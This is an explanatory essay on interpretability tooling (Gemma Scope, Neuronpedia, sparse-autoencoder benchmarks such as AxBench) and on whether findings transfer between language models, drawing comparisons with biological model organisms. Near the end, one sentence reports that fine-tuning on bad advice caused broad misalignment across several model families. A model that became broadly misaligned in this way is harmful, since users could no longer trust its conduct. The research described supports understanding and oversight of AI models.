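The autoencoder is a shallow network, and most of the difficulty in training it is supplying the data. This requires running the language model over billions of tokens and recording its activations. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single point in the network fill about 110 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing such data on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating it again. To train one autoencoder at full speed, they had to read more than a gigabyte of activations per second.

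With that engineering, an autoencoder with 131,000 features could process 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older AI chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens take about a day, so a well-equipped university group could train a dictionary for one layer. But studying how features influence one another, as with circuit-tracer's graphs, requires dictionaries throughout the model, which multiplies the computation needed.

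Groups that use the same released dictionary can also refer to a feature by its number and check each other's claims about it. If each group trained its own dictionary, feature number 500 would be a different feature in each, and the groups might not find the same features at all.

### Gemma Scope and other releases

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, in 2024 under a licence that allows free reuse. It covers three points in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and a few layers of a larger model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the features probably overlap. Including versions with different degrees of sparsity, there are more than 2,000 autoencoders.

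The project used over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a rented chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $1.50 an hour, a fifth of GPT-3's computation would cost about $260,000, excluding storage. This is a rough estimate, but few academic groups could spend that much preparing for an experiment.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first version required, and trained over a trillion weights. The release adds transcoders for every layer, including some that span several layers, and dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3. It also uses a newer training method that fixes some flaws in the first Gemma Scope.

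According to Neuronpedia, the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University released feature dictionaries for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the company Goodfire for a Llama model with 70 billion, and Alibaba for its own Qwen models. OpenAI and the researcher Joseph Bloom each released dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

These releases let one team study many models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies 11 models from three families, using transcoders that Google DeepMind and others had already trained. Missing releases limit what researchers can compare. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its researchers knew of no public transcoders for three of the models they considered, including Gemma 2 9B.

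### From a game to a reference site

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the individual neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that he soon turned it into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations of what made a neuron active. A language model scored them, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use the explanations to train models that could explain neurons accurately.

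He came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, with guidance from Bloom, he closed it and began building tools for researchers. In March of that year the site opened an interface through which other people's programs could request its data. Lin published the code and the data a year later:

| | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | over 4 terabytes | over 5 terabytes |
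| Models | 11 | 40 |
| Features | over 60 million in the published data | over 50 million searchable |

The two feature counts measure different things, so the lower one does not mean the site has lost features. The models now range from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

Because the code is open, a group can run a private copy of the site with dictionaries it has not yet published. Others could also keep the collection online if the organisation that runs it stopped doing so, although somebody would still have to pay for the computers that run the models.

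Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF (a fund for AI safety projects), Anthropic and Manifund. Several methods on the site also come from Anthropic, which is a reason not to treat their prominence there as independent approval.

### What a user can do on a feature page

One feature in Gemma 3 appears to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A typical feature page has a short label at the top. According to *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), such labels usually come from a program that collects the texts in which the feature is most active and prompts a language model to describe what they have in common. The page also shows these texts, so the user can judge the label.

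Next to these, the page lists the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce and shows how often the feature is active. Frequency is a useful check on the feature's label, because if the "scam" feature were active on a fifth of all words, it would have to represent something much broader than scams.

The user can then type in her own text. If all the examples on the page are fraudulent, for instance, she might try a genuine message from a bank to see whether the feature responds to fraud or to any message about an account. She can also save the feature to a list or send a colleague a link to it.

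She can also steer the model by changing the strength of a feature while the model writes. In the toy example, raising the recipe feature from 5 to 10 changes the rebuilt activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8), and the model continues from the new numbers. Google DeepMind demonstrates this with pirate features. When asked about itself, Gemma normally writes that it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with the pirate features turned up it writes that its favourite activity is plundering for treasure. If the model's behaviour changes in the way she would expect from the label, that is better evidence for the label than the examples are.

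The user can find a feature by searching the labels by meaning, or by entering a text and seeing which features respond to it most. Hussein and colleagues also offer a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope features that places similar ones close together. Many of the features concern programming, probably because the training text contained a lot of code.

Searching every feature in this way is like screening the yeast deletion collection, except that a yeast cell has a definite set of genes, while a different autoencoder could divide the same activations into different features. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the model.

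### How methods from closed laboratories reach outsiders

Claude is a closed model, but Anthropic has released some of its research methods in a form that works on open models, and Neuronpedia hosts them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic released in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder rewrites an activation as ordinary sentences, rather than as a list of features like a sparse autoencoder. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a description. A second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone. The description scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

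Neuronpedia first offered two of these systems, both trained by Anthropic, for a Gemma model with 27 billion weights and a Llama model with 70 billion. Researchers can make up to 120 free requests an hour. Anthropic also published the code for training new ones, and Andy Xu made one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia found that Xu's system worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but could not get it to show more complex behaviour, such as planning a poem.

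The main weakness of these systems is that the verbalizer sometimes confabulates, describing things that are not in the activation. The scoring does not fully prevent this, because a description with a false detail can still score well if the rest is enough to rebuild the activation. Lin and Chanin ask readers to develop reliable tests that are hard to game.

The Jacobian lens followed in July 2026. It is a way to find words that an activation inclines the model to say, even if the model does not say them. The code that accompanies the research, *jacobian-lens*, gives the formula:

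lens(h) = unembed(J h), where J is the average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is the activation at some layer, and h_final is the activation at the last layer. Each entry in the table J is how much a small change in one number of h changes one number of h_final, averaged over many texts. Suppose each layer has only one number. If raising h by 0.1 raises h_final by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another, the slopes are 3 and 1, so J is their average, 2. Multiplying an h of 1.5 by J then gives 3. The final step, "unembed", is the model's own way of turning last-layer activations into a score for each word.

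In *Welcome to the J-Space*, Lin and Chanin (2026) use the lens on a Qwen model as it answers the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps, and "spiders" is at the top of the lens's list. This fits the idea that the model first identifies the animal and then counts its legs, but the list alone does not prove that the model used "spiders" to reach the answer. The site also lets users swap one concept for another inside the model, which is a more direct test.

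Neuronpedia supported 12 models within days of the launch and offered ready-made lenses for 36. This was useful because the original code is unmaintained and accepts no contributions, according to a notice on it. The method was also simple enough that the developer of *JLence* could rebuild it from the description alone and run it on Qwen and Gemma models on a laptop. This is better evidence that outsiders can use a method independently than the circuit-tracing study is, because Anthropic helped with that study. Anthropic also asked for outside criticism, including *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which examines the research behind the lens.

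### Whether easy tools keep people on a weak method

The main objection to this infrastructure is that people may choose sparse autoencoders because the dictionaries and web pages already exist, rather than because the method is good. A student can start working on a Gemma Scope feature within minutes, while a less popular method may take weeks of preparation. Computer chess had a similar problem when tournaments drew nearly everyone to deep search.

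*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, is the best-known evidence that sparse autoencoders are weak. It took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope and compared methods on detecting whether a text contains a concept and on steering a model to include the concept in its answers. For steering, a language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score 0.

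| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting means asking a language model to include the concept or to judge whether it is present. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. This simple method beat the sparse autoencoder on both tasks, with a tiny fraction of the training compute.

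The comparison somewhat favoured difference in means, which had 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the basic autoencoder had only Neuronpedia's label. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick a feature, the autoencoder nearly matched difference in means at detection but did no better at steering. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. Bad labels on a shared site can therefore cause errors in other people's research, much like the faulty strains in the yeast collection.

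In March 2025, two months after *AxBench*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported a negative result. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. Features from sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to labelled examples. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment". Seven of the eight authors had worked on Gemma Scope, so they had reason to hope for a better result.

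Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also tested the method on detection under difficult conditions. It outperformed simpler methods on some datasets, but adding it to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve the results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that newer autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately without doing clearly better on such tasks. Researchers who judged progress by the loss formula could so have thought the method was becoming more useful when it was not.

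SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others, is an attempt to measure more than this. It tests whether people or language models can explain the features, whether separate concepts end up in separate features, and whether the features help with practical tasks such as making a model forget a subject. It is mainly meant for comparing autoencoders with one another, so the top-ranked autoencoder could still be worse than a linear probe for a particular job.

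### The reply to AxBench

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that *AxBench* underrated sparse autoencoders. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users mark their posts with subjects such as "baseball". They checked how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag, and kept each forum's 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the fine-tuned adapter in *AxBench*, but below prompting.

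This is good evidence that some features steer much better than the *AxBench* average suggests, but the two tests are not directly comparable. *AxBench* started from a sample of the site's labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features with the best matches. Their subjects were also easier, and prompting scored higher on them too. The adapter might have done so as well, but they appear to have taken its score from *AxBench* without rerunning it on the new subjects.

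They reply that easier subjects alone would not explain why the gap between features and prompting almost closed in the scores for including the concept. Even features that kept their old Neuronpedia labels steered better if the new procedure had selected them, so the improvement came partly from choosing better features, not only from labeling them better.

However, the new procedure needs thousands of labelled posts. This test does not measure a sparse autoencoder's ability to find concepts nobody has thought to label, which is one of its main attractions. Jørgensen and Hansen also do not recommend steering for controlling models in products. They describe it as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking what a feature does. The simpler methods still seem the better first choice for a researcher who already has examples of the concept she wants to detect.

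### How far the platform has moved on

The shared dictionaries made it easier to use sparse autoencoders and to find their faults. *AxBench* used Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia's labels, and its team chose its two models because dictionaries for them already existed. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* used released dictionaries to question how much the dictionaries add to a model's ordinary units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* similarly describes many transcoder features in its subtitle as "neurons in disguise". If every group had trained its own autoencoders, supporters could have blamed each bad result on poor training.

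Neuronpedia does not depend on the method. Lin reports that the site added a way to search the concepts from *AxBench* as an alternative to features, its best-known content. A page with examples, a text box and a steering control works for any direction in a model's activations, however the researcher found it. A dictionary is much harder to reuse for another method, so dictionaries are more likely than the website to keep researchers using a weak method.

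Much of the newer work on the site concerns methods other than sparse autoencoders. Besides circuit-tracer, the site has the Assistant Axis, for monitoring a chatbot's character, and HeadVis, for examining attention heads. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, HeadVis launched in June 2026 with more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. An improved Jacobian lens and a project from the MIT Media Lab followed in October. The interp-engine library is also not specific to sparse autoencoders.

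Most of the dictionaries and other releases listed on the site are still sparse autoencoders, and contributors added new ones for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. The organisation behind Neuronpedia also maintains SAELens, the library that many researchers use to train and load sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its team reduced its research on the method. A laboratory can reasonably stop improving a tool and still supply it to others, but a large new release also gives outsiders a reason to keep using it.

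The newer methods could attract users in the same way before anyone knows how well they work. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin tried using natural language autoencoders to label the features of sparse autoencoders. They got some reasonable labels and made the procedure available on the site, though they said they had "no idea why this (sometimes) works".

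## How far findings in one standard system hold in others

Geneticists who spent decades studying one species of fly expected much of what they learned to hold in other animals. Interpretability researchers who concentrate on GPT-2 small or Gemma are making a similar assumption about other language models. If findings don't carry over, a shared system could help a field grow quickly while its researchers learn little about other systems.

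### Why related species often work alike

Common descent is the main reason to expect findings in one animal to hold in others. Species inherit genes from shared ancestors, and natural selection tends to preserve genes that much of the body depends on. In *Model Organisms*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2020) add that descent only makes this plausible, and that researchers still need evidence in each case.

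Hox genes are the best-known case in which findings from flies held in other animals. They control which body part forms at each point between head and tail. When a fly's *Antennapedia* gene is active in the wrong place, for example, legs grow where the antennae should be. In the 1980s biologists noticed that these genes share a stretch of about 180 DNA letters, and they used it to find related genes in frogs, mice and humans. A fly has eight Hox genes and a human has 39, but in both species the genes lie along the chromosomes in roughly the same order as the body regions they control. Flies and mammals probably inherited this order from a common ancestor, since they are unlikely to have evolved it separately.

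Similar DNA does not prove that two genes do the same job, and *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs* describes swapping them between species as a more rigorous test. In *Systematic humanization of yeast genes reveals conserved functions and genetic modularity*, Kachroo, Laurent and colleagues (2015) tested 414 genes that yeast need to survive. They replaced each one with its human counterpart and checked whether the cells could still grow. The human gene worked in about 195 cases (47%), although the last common ancestor of yeast and humans lived around a billion years ago.

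The success rate depended heavily on what the genes do. According to Science News, human genes worked about 90% of the time for some functions, such as processing fats, but very few genes involved in cell growth and death could be exchanged. DNA sequence similarity only partly predicted the result. The process a gene belonged to was a better predictor, because genes in the same process tended to succeed or fail together. A yeast geneticist who wonders whether a result will hold in humans should therefore look at how other genes in the same process fared, rather than at the overall success rate of 47%.

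The 47% may understate how many genes have kept their function. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* points out that a human gene can fail in yeast even if its function has not changed, because its protein may not fit the yeast proteins it has to work with. But Kachroo and colleagues could only test genes with a recognisable human counterpart, and a human gene that keeps yeast alive may have further roles in the human body that no yeast experiment would reveal.

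### Which features, and in which species

Whether yeast is a good model for humans depends on what researchers are studying. Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish an organism's target (the phenomenon under study) from its scope (the species to which the results should apply), and the scope can change with the target. Results from yeast seem to apply to humans when the target is how cells make sterols, a group of fats, but much less when the target is how cells begin to copy their DNA.

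Other philosophers doubt that representation is the right idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several alternatives. Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie regard a laboratory animal as a specimen from a larger population, so whether a finding holds in another species depends on how closely the species are related and whether they share the mechanism. Marcel Weber emphasises that standard organisms are tools for finding causes. For Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, the organism carries models, which scientists build from selected parts of it, rather than being a model itself.

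If researchers treat an animal as a specimen, the obvious worry is whether it is typical. If they treat it as a tool, an untypical animal may be good for discovering a cause, but they need another reason to think the same cause operates elsewhere.

The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes two uses of animals in research. An exemplar stands for a whole group, as the zebrafish does for vertebrate embryos, so it should be typical of that group. A surrogate replaces one species, usually humans, and needs to match it only in the respect under study.

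### Convenient species can be unusual ones

Bolker argued in 1995 that the standard species are a sample that is biased as well as small. Laboratories prefer animals that develop quickly, breed young and stay small, and such animals tend to be unusual in other ways too. Their embryos often follow a rigid plan that varies little with the surroundings. The worm *C. elegans*, for example, has a nearly invariable cell lineage. A biologist who knew only fast developers might conclude that temperature and diet hardly affect how embryos grow. Adding more species would not correct the mistake if she chose those for speed too.

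Standardisation can make an animal even less representative. Laboratories breed out natural variation and keep mice in very clean conditions. Some researchers now reintroduce microbes to make their mice more like patients.

Publication figures do not clearly support some critics' fear that standard species are crowding out the rest of biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an analysis of 817,239 publications in which the share using model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. In the journal *Genetics*, however, the share rose, and by 2010 only a quarter of its articles used other species.

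Bolker's objection is strongest for findings about development, because laboratories chose their species for how they develop. It applies less to Hox genes. Biologists first studied these in a fast-developing fly and then found them across the animal kingdom, so a species with unusual developmental timing can still have genes typical of other animals.

### Two readings of the same inflamed mice

The mouse is the usual stand-in for human patients, but Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) claimed in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* that it is a poor one for severe inflammation. They noted that nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients had all failed. The team had blood samples from 167 people with serious injuries, 244 with burns and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of bacterial toxin, along with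 samples from mice in corresponding experiments. They picked 4,918 genes whose activity had at least doubled or halved in the humans and checked how the activity of the same genes changed in the mice.

A year later, Takao and Miyakawa (2014), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They looked at genes whose activity had changed significantly in both species. A university press release of the same title (Medical Xpress, 2014) gives their main results. The table compares the two analyses. R² ranges from 0, when the changes in one group don't help predict those in the other, to 1, when they predict them perfectly.

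| Comparison | Genes included | Changed in the same direction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human burns and human injuries | Changed in humans | 97% | 0.91 |
| Humans and mice, Seok and colleagues | Changed in humans | 47–63% | 0–0.09 |
| Humans and mice, Takao and Miyakawa | Changed in both | 77–93% | 0.13–0.35 |

(Takao and Miyakawa's results are for R, from 0.36 to 0.59, so the table gives the squares.)

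The choice of genes can produce such a difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 genes change in human patients and only 200 also respond in mice. The other 800 will still show small random changes when measured in mice, and about half of those changes will match the human direction by chance.

| Genes that respond in | Number | Same direction in both species |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and mice | 200 | 170 (85%) |
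| Humans only | 800 | 400 (50%) |
| Humans, with or without mice | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

Agreement between the two species is 57% across the 1,000 genes that respond in humans, just above the 50% expected by chance, and 85% across the 200 that respond in both species. Both figures are correct. Selecting the shared genes doesn't by itself explain the 85%, because they would agree only about half the time if the two species responded independently. But the 85% leaves out the 800 genes that respond in humans and not in mice.

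A scientist who finds a gene that changes in her mice usually wants to know whether it also changes in patients. She therefore needs to know what share of the genes that respond in mice also respond in humans in the same direction. Suppose 500 genes respond in mice, 300 of them only in mice, and 170 also respond in humans in the same direction. The share is then 34%. When Seok and colleagues started from the genes that respond in mice, the correlations between mouse and human responses rose only slightly, to 0.22 at most. This is some evidence that the mouse is a weak guide even when the researcher begins with it.

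Gene activity also returned to normal faster in the mice, within hours to four days, compared with one to six months or more in patients. A drug that works in a mouse on the second day may have no obvious equivalent in a person.

In *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) tried to avoid choosing genes by including every gene they had data for. They grouped the genes into known inflammatory pathways and examined which pathways changed in each of eight human and nine mouse studies. The pattern of changes matched better than chance in 96% of comparisons between human studies, 57% between a human and a mouse study, and 47% between mouse studies. They also criticised Takao and Miyakawa's method for making almost everything look similar. When they applied it to more of the data, 121 of 137 comparisons were significant, so it could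 not distinguish good mouse experiments from bad ones.

The mouse experiments thus agreed with human disease slightly more often than with one another. Infecting mice with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or puncturing part of the gut, produced a response that matched the human studies about as closely as those studies matched each other. Feeding mice a bacterial toxin did not produce a matching response. All these experiments used the same standard animal, so much of the disagreement about "the mouse" may be about what researchers did to it.

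The human figures may also be slightly inflated. Weidner and colleagues note that both earlier teams ignored the effects of patients' treatment. Burn and accident victims both receive intensive care, which could make their blood look more alike than their injuries alone would. The argument has continued, and *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model* (2022) again supported the mouse as a model.

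### What could replace common descent in language models

Separately trained language models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, inherit nothing from one another because each starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuned versions of one model all start from the same weights. Even so, most separately trained models have similar architectures and first learn to predict the next token in similar kinds of text.

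Any likeness between models is therefore closer to convergent evolution, in which animals such as birds and bats evolved wings separately because they faced the same problem. This is a narrower reason to expect findings to carry over, because shared descent can preserve even arbitrary details, such as the order of the Hox genes, while a shared task favors only features that are useful for it. For instance, the numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 6 to do the same job in two models.

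In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they get larger. If the hypothesis is right, findings should carry over best between the largest networks.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

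| Type of correspondence | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job |
| Developmental | The parts form at the same stage of training |
| Positional | The parts are in the same layer, or equally deep in the network |
| Relational | The parts connect to other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | The parts have a similar geometry in the weights or activations |

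Trott regards the first as the minimum. The others are separate questions, much as two species can use the same gene at different ages.

### The same part in 36 small models

To try out this scheme, Trott studied one of the simplest parts a language model can have, an attention head that attends to the previous token. EleutherAI has released nine versions of each of four small Pythia models, trained on the same data from different random starts. Trott ran English stories through all 36 versions at 16 points in their training and calculated how much of its attention each head gave to the previous token.

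Such heads appeared in all four sizes at nearly the same time, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Their location was much less predictable. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the different sizes shared little beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. A researcher who found such a head in one Pythia model could predict fairly well when one would form in another, but not where.

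Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads gave more attention to the previous token. The curves of two larger models also resembled each other more than those of two smaller ones. This fits Huh's hypothesis but is weak support for it, because the largest model had only 410 million weights. Correlations between the curves averaged 0.99 within a size and 0.95 between sizes, but two curves that both start low, rise sharply and level off will correlate strongly even if they differ in detail.

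The test was also easy. The models shared an architecture and training data, the attention head is about as simple as one can be, and Trott measured what it attended to, not its contribution to the output. He accepts these limits and argues that findings should at least carry over in a case like this. Failure here would have been a serious problem for the field, so the success is useful, but it is weak evidence that findings will carry over in harder cases.

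Induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, are a stronger case. If a text mentions "Professor Okafor" and later says "Professor" again, an induction head can help the model produce "Okafor". According to Trott, other researchers have found these heads in models of many sizes, where they form at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and work with the same kind of earlier head. If models develop similar mechanisms because they share a task, this agreement is to be expected, since induction heads are useful for predicting almost any text. Researchers still dispute how much the heads contribute to a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

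### Neurons, features and circuits

How often more specific parts recur across models depends on the unit being compared. To find matching neurons, researchers run two models on the same text and look for pairs that are active on the same words. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and found that just 1 to 5% of neurons recurred consistently.

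The 1 to 5% figure may understate how many concepts the models shared, because two models can mix the same concepts across their neurons in different ways. Feature dictionaries are an attempt to undo this mixing. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) used them to compare a standard language model with one built on Mamba, a different architecture, and reported that most features were similar in the two.

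Features are also hard to match between models. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that write code, points out that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence. Researchers must create one, and the share of features that match depends on how similar two features must be to count as a match. If one model's dictionary has a single feature for dogs and the other's has separate features for large and small dogs, a strict test finds no match and a lenient one finds two. Geneticists rarely have this much freedom in matching genes, because a gene has definite ends.

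*What, Where, and How* also compared how much the models share between programming languages. The ranking was the same across models, but the amount of sharing differed. If that pattern is common, researchers can be more confident that a ranking found in one model will hold in others than that a measured amount will.

Whether a circuit explains a model's behaviour on other versions of a task can depend on which version researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether a circuit found with one version of a task explains the same model's behaviour on another. The researchers wrote 32 versions of four tasks, including seven of the name task that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small. In 86 of 136 pairs, the circuit from one version worked on the other, but not vice versa.

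The overlap between two circuits' strongest connections was a poor guide to whether the circuits would transfer. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of these connections found in both circuits by the number found in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs where transfer failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs where it worked in both. If each circuit has 100 connections, those medians correspond to about 62 and about 70 shared connections.

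If the name circuit fails in a second model, a difference between the models may not be the cause, because the circuit might also have failed in GPT-2 on the same sentences. Mouse researchers had the same difficulty, since mouse experiments disagreed with each other as often as they disagreed with results from patients. In both fields, researchers who compare two systems also need to compare results within one system as a baseline.

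A more demanding test would follow the experiments that swap human genes into yeast. Researchers could take a direction or a component from one model, translate it into the other model's activations, and check whether it has the same effect there. A failure would be hard to interpret, as it is with human genes in yeast, because the translation might be at fault.

### What has carried over so far

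Methods have transferred best between systems. Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing all work on several families of models, much as the gene-mapping method that fly researchers developed worked in other species. This is useful, but it does not show that the models are alike, since one method can work on different things, as a microscope does on plants and animals.

Some general mechanisms also appear in more than one model. Besides induction heads, researchers have found that when they switch off some parts of a model, the remaining parts take over, both in GPT-2 small and in a model trained differently. Trott also cites work that found similarly structured circuits in models trained on different human languages, so the similarity does not depend on identical training text. Training on bad advice has led to broad misalignment in several model families, though training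 on insecure code causes it much less reliably.

The evidence is weakest for particular features and exact circuits. Most capable models may well represent a concept such as Texas, but a feature's number, layer and precise strength are specific to one dictionary for one model. Even a circuit with the expected main path can differ in its details, as with the shortcuts in Gemma 2's graph for the Dallas question.

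Better automation could make it less important whether findings carry over from one model to another. If software can find the circuits in any new model within hours, researchers have little need to guess from an old one. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. He is probably right, but carrying findings over would still be much less useful in practice for open models.

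It would not fall for the largest closed models, where outsiders have to infer from open models or rely on what the companies publish. There is very little evidence to support that inference. Trott's largest model has about a thousandth as many weights as the largest open Llama. The newest commercial models also receive a lot of training after learning to predict text, such as rewards for completing long tasks, so the argument from a common training goal is weaker for them than for Pythia.

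The open models are not a random sample either. Trott observes that developers release models for commercial or research reasons, and interpretability researchers then favour those that are small and well supported. Bolker's problem applies here too, because the models that are easiest to study may also differ from the others in ways that matter.

A company could test some of this without publishing its weights. Outside researchers would use several open models to predict, in writing, what the closed model will show, and the company would run the experiments and report every result, including the failed predictions. Even 20 predictions would be informative. If 18 came true, the open models would look like reasonable stand-ins, at least for findings of that kind.
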